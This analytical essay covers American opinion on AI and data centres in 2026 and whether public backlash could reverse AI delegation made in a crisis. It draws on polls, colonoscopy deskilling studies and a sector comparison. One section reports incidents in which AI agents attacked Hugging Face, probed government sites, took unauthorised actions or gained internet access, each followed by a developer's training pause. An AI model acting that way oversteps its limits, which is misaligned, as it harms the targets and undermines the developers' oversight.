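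After February, however, opposition rose by nine points among Republicans and Democrats alike. Party cues can't easily explain why Republicans turned against something their own president was defending. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that Donald Trump even accused communities that blocked data centres of choosing poverty. The polling figures are uncertain, however, because Marquette put the August question to only half of its sample, about 445 people. That leaves perhaps 200 in each party, with a margin of error of eight or nine points. The dip among Democrats in March shows how much such figures can vary.

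The parties have given voters much weaker cues on AI itself. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. A gap may have opened since. In the Associated Press poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, though YouGov had found a gap of only five points on a similar question around the start of June. Pointer reports that when people were asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

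### Is the public reacting to policy?

The thermostatic model concerns what government supplies. Most of the AI that Americans encounter comes from companies, so "too fast" is a relative preference about something the government does not directly provide. Annenberg's question about regulation fits the model better. In its summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% said too much and 22% said about the right amount, which put net support for more regulation at +60.

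That figure also did not change significantly between spring and summer, and the model gives no reason to expect a change, because Washington had passed no major law regulating AI. When policy doesn't change, researchers can't tell whether people would react if it did. The public's wish for more regulation is equally compatible with thermostatic opinion and with people who would give the same answer whatever the government did.

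If the thermostatic model does apply to AI, a well-publicised law would satisfy part of the demand for regulation and lower net support for further rules, even if every AI system remained in place. This counts against the expectation that anger at AI will keep building.

Data centres fit the thermostatic model more closely, because public authorities decide whether companies may build them. The model predicts that public support for construction will fall as construction increases. The speed of the change in opinion is harder to explain. Few Americans can have had a new data centre open near them between March and July 2026, so most who changed their minds must have been reacting to plans, campaigns or reports. That alone doesn't rule out a thermostatic response, since the public also responded to American defence budgets before the money was spent.

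Marquette's February survey complicates the idea that news drove the change. Among Wisconsin voters who had heard a lot about data centres, 74% said the costs were greater than the benefits, as did 73% of those who had heard nothing at all. People who had heard nothing must be judging data centres by something else, quite possibly their opinion of AI. Of those who thought AI was developing too quickly, 79% said the costs were greater, compared with 45% of everyone else. When voters picked the two most important costs, 52% chose the strain on water supplies, 45% chose the statement that AI is not something we should develop, and only 35% chose higher electricity prices.

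Dislike of AI therefore helps to explain who opposes data centres, but not why opposition grew in 2026, because dislike of AI did not grow with it in Annenberg's surveys. Most likely, construction and campaigning gave people who were already uneasy about AI something nearby to oppose. That would be a form of public responsiveness, but researchers would need to count approved projects in each region to test it properly.

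### More use and more worry

AI use rose while concern stayed high. The share of adults who use chatbots went from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily personal use grew from 15% to 21% between April and November 2025.

Two readings of this don't fit the figures well. Sceptics of the backlash treat it as proof that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. A thermostatic reading is that people may want less AI because there is more of it. Concern in Pew's series was flat from 2023 to 2026 while AI use spread, so the series shows no steady reaction to the amount of AI.

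People who use AI are less negative about it. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Part of this gap presumably exists because people who like AI are more willing to try it. But even if using AI caused the whole difference between non-users and light users, the 16-point rise in chatbot use would have cut the share of pessimists by only about two points. Wider use therefore does little to reduce discontent, and other causes of worry would have had to outweigh only that small effect.

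Opposition to data centres differed little by AI use, at 64% among non-users and 60% among both light and heavy users. A student can use a chatbot for an essay and still fear for the job she hopes to get afterwards, just as shoppers in 1946 could support price control and pay the butcher extra. Her use shows that she finds the tool worth its price, but not whether she would vote to restrict what employers or government offices do with AI.

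### How much do voters care?

The case that the backlash is overstated rests mainly on one figure. In August 2026, just 5% of Wisconsin voters named data centres as their most important issue, while 43% named inflation and the cost of living. Martinez (2026), in *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election*, infers that opposition to data centres may not affect the election. The Badger Institute, a Wisconsin think tank, adds in *Plethora of polls show ‘emotional response to arguments,’ says Port mayor* that respondents knew little about data centres.

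Soroka and Wlezien's idea of multiplying a preference by its importance offers a rough way to interpret that 5%. In the same survey, 67% of Wisconsin voters favoured banning data-centre construction for at least a year and 33% opposed it, a lead of 34 points. Multiplying that lead by 0.05 gives 1.7. A policy on inflation would reach the same figure with a lead of only 4 points, since 0.43 × 4 is also about 1.7. The share of voters who call an issue their most important is a crude measure of how much everyone cares about it, but a politician with limited time would make a similar calculation.

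The calculation doesn't hold where a few determined people can decide the matter. Gallup found that 48% of Americans strongly opposed a local data centre and 7% strongly favoured one. Planning disputes happen in town halls, where a hundred angry residents can have a lot of influence, and they concern buildings that don't exist yet. Urban Milwaukee reports that public opposition led to projects being cancelled or shelved in the Wisconsin towns of DeForest and Menomonie.

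The effect is harder to find in statewide elections. The Daily Signal claimed that opposition to data centres had upended the governor's race in Wisconsin (*Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor’s Race*). In the last Marquette poll before the vote on 3 November 2026, the Democrat David Crowley led the Republican Tom Tiffany by 51% to 44% among likely voters (Conway, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%*). Voters thought Crowley would do more about data centres, but they thought the same about health-care costs and education, and only 37% approved of President Trump's performance. Even a clear victory for Crowley would therefore be poor evidence that data centres had decided the race.

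### What governments have done

Governments have acted furthest on data centres, the issue where opinion moved most. Annenberg's researchers note that by the summer of 2026 both New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Democrats run New York and Republicans run Texas, which fits an issue where majorities of both parties agree. This looks like policy representation, although worries about the electricity grid could have influenced officials as well as voters.

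A pause on data centre permits does not reduce the delegation of decisions to AI. Existing data centres stay open, and companies can build new ones in other states. A benefits office in Albany can still send its files to computers in another state after New York stops issuing permits. Scarce computing power might eventually make AI more expensive and slow its spread, but it would not return decisions already delegated to AI to caseworkers.

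Congress has been better at stopping AI measures than at passing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The vote came before opinion moved on data centres, so it can't have been a response to that shift. It left states free to act but didn't itself regulate AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

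The president has since dismissed calls for more regulation, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. Members of both parties have proposed bills, but none was close to passing when Congress went into recess before the elections, Pointer reports. In September 2026, the White House and major AI companies instead reached a voluntary accord that calls for internal and external reviews. The companies signed it the day after the Associated Press finished interviews for a poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

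Net support of +60 for more regulation has therefore produced very little federal regulation. One reason may be that voters don't agree on who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Politicians may also face less pressure to act because people expect little of them. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% of people don't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% don't trust the companies.

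### Rules on who decides

State laws on AI making decisions are narrow. Since January 2025, California has required that a doctor or other qualified professional, not software alone, make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy. Legislators passed both laws before the surge over data centres, and both do more to protect existing human roles than to restore lost ones.

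Public demand for reversing AI delegation seems weaker than the headline figures suggest. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas and subtracted the share expecting a negative effect from the share expecting a positive one. Privacy scored −63 and jobs −46. The effectiveness of government services scored −7, the smallest negative score. Americans' anger about AI is mostly not about its use in the government offices that would delegate decisions to it in a crisis, perhaps because people seldom see it there.

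When pollsters ask about decisions, people want a human involved but don't necessarily want AI excluded. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in March how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than people. 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% a human alone, and 3% AI alone. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar attitude, based on a large online survey that did not use a random sample.

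On paper, an agency could meet that wish with a caseworker who has two minutes to sign each of the system's recommendations.

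## Would backlash undo AI delegation made in a crisis, or come too late?

Suppose a recession begins just after the American elections of November 2026, and a federal benefits agency handles the surge in claims by letting an AI system decide most of them. Voters next choose a president two years later, in November 2028.

Some writers expect a strong reaction by then. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, who studies technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election because lost jobs and other disruption will have affected voters personally. Brookings cites a similar forecast from Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator. He predicted in his 2023 book *Techlash* that rapid innovation and concentrated wealth would lead the public to demand oversight.

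Neither forecast has agencies taking decisions back from AI. McGuire wants the government to test models before release, limit its own use of AI for surveillance and support workers who lose their jobs. He thinks a drastic pause in AI development is as politically unsustainable as the present lack of federal regulation. The backlash he expects could come in time and still leave AI deciding benefit claims under stricter rules.

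### Would people notice?

A claimant may not be able to tell whether an AI system or a caseworker wrote a refusal letter. Delegation inside companies is even harder to see. For example, a bank's customers can't tell whether a person or a program set their credit limit.

People do sometimes notice what happens inside agencies. Brookings describes how Elon Musk's team, the Department of Government Efficiency, spread AI through federal agencies in 2025 and quickly became unpopular. But the team had a famous leader, and it was also cutting budgets and gaining access to sensitive data, so its unpopularity is weak evidence of how people would react to AI alone.

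Delegating work to AI can also remove the people who would have told the public what an agency was doing. Americans learned the details of the NSA's telephone programme from a contractor who worked there. If AI lets an office do the same work with a tenth of the staff, fewer people can spot a fault and report it.

On the other hand, an automated system tends to repeat its mistakes. A faulty rule can wrong thousands of people in the same way, whereas a careless caseworker may wrong a few dozen in ways that nobody connects. Software can also keep a record of every decision for a court or an auditor to examine. Whether these features help depends on how soon the victims can compare their cases. Exam students in England could do so in a morning, but Robodebt's victims received their letters over several years.

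### Would they want less of it?

AI is already unpopular, and the end of an emergency would remove an agency's best excuse for using it. But Americans worry less about AI in government services than about privacy or jobs, and most would accept AI in decisions if a human is also involved.

Some delegated systems also work better than what they replaced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Few women who knew these figures would want the old method back, and for good reason. So when the public leaves a delegation in place, the feedback has not necessarily failed.

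### Would anyone act?

Taking decisions back from AI costs money, and a company that does so may lose business to rivals that don't. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect similar pressure between countries, especially in defence.

A law can remove much of this pressure inside one country because it binds every competitor. For example, California requires a qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment. Every insurer the rule covers must comply, so none of them gains by ignoring it. A legislature cannot bind a foreign army this way. A benefits agency has no competitors, but its budget may create similar pressure once the finance ministry has included the savings in its plans.

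Kulveit and colleagues also explain why governments might stop responding to public opinion. States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave rulers a reason to educate people, extend political rights and avoid provoking a revolt. States that live on oil income need their citizens' taxes less, and their citizens tend to have less say. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the work of officials, police and soldiers, other states would become more like oil states. People could still vote and protest, but a government would lose less by ignoring them, and it would employ fewer people who might refuse an order.

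This argument is stronger for the long run than for a system adopted in 2026 and contested in 2028. Unless AI takes over work far faster than it has so far, a government in 2028 will still need human taxpayers and soldiers. People can also have leverage through the courts, which ruled against Robodebt and SyRI even though the people those systems harmed had little economic weight. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers.

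But courts may not be a permanent exception, since Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to delegate legal work too. The argument is also more worrying for a series of crises than for a single one, because if each emergency makes the state depend a little less on people, the public will have less leverage to reverse the next expansion.

### How much could delegation grow in the meantime?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, a problem with controlling any new technology. While the technology is new, society could change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their businesses, jobs and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

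An emergency shortens the early period, when control is easy, because officials skip trials and adopt a system everywhere at once. It may also reveal the harm sooner, since many people encounter the system in the same week. Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out badly, because nobody can predict every harm.

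Simple arithmetic shows how much a delay could matter. Let T be the number of months in which delegation doubles, and L the feedback delay in months. By the time of the reversal, delegation has grown by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

If the delay L is 24, as in the benefits example, delegation doubles when the doubling time T is 24 and grows to 16 times its starting level when T is 6. The table gives the growth factor for other delays and doubling times.

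| Feedback delay | T = 28 months | T = 24 months | T = 12 months | T = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months, as for the seat-belt interlock | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 24 months | 1.8 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 48 months, a little less than Robodebt took | 3.3 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The first doubling time comes from the US Census Bureau's survey of firms. The share using AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months of 2025–26, and at that rate it would double in about 28 months:

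T = 8 × ln 2 / ln(22/18) ≈ 28

Rounding makes this estimate uncertain. If the true figures were 18.5% and 21.5%, the doubling time would be 37 months, and if they were 17.5% and 22.5%, it would be 22 months. Over a two-year delay, AI use would grow to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its present level. Eight months of data is also too little to show whether growth is exponential. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 34% after two years, about 1.5 times its present level.

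A crisis could shorten the doubling time, T, considerably, as the pandemic did for telehealth. A faster response would then make a much bigger difference. If T is 6 months, cutting the delay from 24 months to 12 reduces growth from 16 times to 4 times, but if T is 28 months, the same cut reduces it only from 1.8 times to 1.3 times.

The formula stops working when little remains to delegate. A share of 22% can't grow sixteenfold, and an agency that hands over 80% of its claims to AI on the first day can't double that share. The Census figures also count a firm that uses AI to draft emails the same as one that lets AI approve loans, so they measure how widely firms use AI rather than how many decisions people have given up.

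Using the doubling time of AI's capabilities for T would be a worse mistake. McGuire cites two studies in which the capabilities of the leading models doubled about every four months, and calculates that models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. With T = 4 and L = 24, the formula gives 64. But a hospital that replaces its triage software with a version 64 times as capable may still delegate exactly the same decisions. Better models make more tasks suitable for delegation, but managers, budgets, laws and habits determine how quickly people delegate them.

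### Does size make reversal impossible?

The British government ended identity cards for a whole population in a day, so a policy that covers everyone can still be reversed quickly. How easily a government could undo AI delegation depends less on how many decisions the AI system makes than on whether people can still make those decisions themselves.

Suppose the benefits agency needs 100 caseworkers to decide all its claims by hand in a normal year. It adopts the AI system, stops hiring and loses 10% of its caseworkers each year. After two years it has 81. To go back to deciding every claim by hand, it must hire 19 more, whether the system had been deciding 20% of the claims or 80%. After four years it has 66 and must hire 34. Fast delegation makes reversal harder mainly by encouraging the agency to reduce its staff.

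If the recession doubles the number of claims, the agency needs 200 caseworkers, and after two years it is 119 short. Once claims return to normal, the shortage falls back to 19. So reversal can become feasible as well as popular once an emergency ends, and a backlash during the worst months may come too early to succeed.

Delegation is harder to reverse in professions where workers are scarce. If a breast-screening programme cut its staff in line with the 44% fall in reading work, returning to the old method would take about 80% more reading than the remaining radiologists could do, and new ones need years of training. Kulveit and colleagues add that the supply of skilled people may shrink before the AI arrives, because people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect a machine to replace. Such predictions can be wrong, and people can ignore them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey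 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals kept training them.

### Do people lose the skills?

Caseworkers or doctors who stay in their jobs may still get worse at work they no longer do without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

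Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

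The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have found less. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, he also doubted that a doctor with more than 27 years of experience would lose real skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

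Two further objections are weaker than they look. The first is that the patients differed before and after, but the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. The second, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that the number of adenomas per examination did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In Zhou's data, it fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, however, did not fall.

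A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a reversal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, and no worse afterwards than before. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill.

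Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work was measured. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may have faded before they were tested. If so, a hospital that stopped using AI could expect its doctors to recover their skills. But the Norwegian trial was too small to settle the matter. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

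Experiments outside medicine also give mixed results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave randomly chosen people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then took it away without warning. In the better-controlled of their two fraction experiments, this group solved 71% of the final problems, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 77%. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the result may reflect a brief loss of effort more than a loss of skill.

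*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial in which software engineers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. It also describes a trial in which access to an assistant raised people's unaided test scores, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains lasted for people who asked the assistant to explain things, but not for those who had it write text for them. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

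Sánchez found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that professionals quickly forget how to do their jobs. But none of these studies followed people through ten years of heavy AI use, or tested doctors who had never learned to work without it. If a delegation lasts that long, the loss of trained staff is a better-established danger than the loss of skill among those who remain.

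### Why the developers' pauses are a poor guide

AI companies stopped some of their work within days or weeks of the 2026 incidents, which might suggest that feedback on AI can be very fast. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later reported that it restarted a larger training run on 28 August.

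After its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

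These pauses are weak evidence of whether the public could reverse a delegation. The companies reviewed the incidents themselves, already had the authority to stop, and decided when to start again. Outside pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that lawmakers and experts were calling for a slowdown. But the companies were halting the development of new models, so benefits offices didn't have to find caseworkers and hospitals didn't have to put nurses back on triage.

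The pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It still paused some training that summer. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But both companies could expect to resume within weeks, whereas an agency that ends an AI delegation gives up the benefits permanently.

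### Four sectors compared

The likelihood of reversal varies widely with the kind of work. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Sector | Would people notice? | Human fallback | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits administration | They see refusals, but often not the cause | Good while caseworkers remain, and new ones can learn the job fairly quickly | Little, but budgets come to depend on the savings |
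| Medicine | Patients often don't, but doctors do | Good while doctors still practise unaided, but slow to rebuild | Moderate |
| Finance | Borrowers see refusals, but almost nobody sees trading | Fair for loans, poor for high-speed trading | Strong |
| Defence | Rarely, because much of it is secret | Weak where the armed forces have come to rely on speed | Very strong |

AI delegation is technically easiest to reverse in benefits administration. In Michigan, for example, staff took fraud decisions back from MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment insurance system. The difficulty is political, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

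Medical professionals can reverse a delegation to AI without public pressure. Zhou's hospital unit at Stanford tried AI software for colonoscopies for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, so the unit did not keep it. Dropping it was easy because every doctor could still do the examination alone. A hospital that adopted AI because a third of its nurses were ill would find such a comparison harder to run.

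In finance, people could take back lending decisions more easily than high-speed trading. American lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit, which gives people something to challenge, and a bank could hire loan officers again if the law made its competitors do the same. High-speed trading programs act in fractions of a second, too fast for a human to take over, so regulators would have to slow down or restrict the trading itself.

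Backlash is least likely to undo AI delegation in defence. McGuire reports that, according to the admiral commanding American operations in Iran, AI cut the time needed to identify targets from "hours and sometimes even days" to "seconds". A force that returned to human analysts could carry out far fewer strikes, and a government would hesitate to order that while an enemy kept its own systems. McGuire expects the public to side with the military because he thinks Americans will not accept losing their technological edge. A strong backlash against AI at home could therefore leave military AI untouched.

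### Which safeguards repair which link?

Disclosure helps with the first link. An agency could state on every decision letter that software made or recommended the decision, and publish the software's error rates and how many people appeal successfully. Disclosure also helps with the second link by giving people better grounds for deciding whether they want less of the system, but it shouldn't push them towards either answer. For secret military programmes, a government may accept no more than disclosure to a committee of legislators.

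A sunset clause helps with the third link because officials no longer have to start the reversal. But organised supporters can win repeated renewals, as with telehealth. Legislators who dislike an AI system may also renew it because nobody is left to do the work.

Keeping some staff helps with the fourth link. The benefits agency could have about 10 of its original 100 caseworkers decide a random 10% of claims by hand. It could then compare their decisions with the system's, and the comparison would also give it figures to disclose. Those 10 people could not take back all the work at once, but they could train others.

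But some practice without AI may not be enough to maintain skills. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the drop, an agency would need to give its staff some work to do without AI and regularly test how well they do it.

The staffing plan also has to leave the agency able to return to deciding claims by hand when the expiry date arrives. If the agency loses 10 caseworkers in the first year and more in the second, but can recruit and train only 10 at short notice, it can return to manual decisions after one year but not after two. With an expiry date in the second year, legislators would vote on the system when they no longer had a workable alternative.
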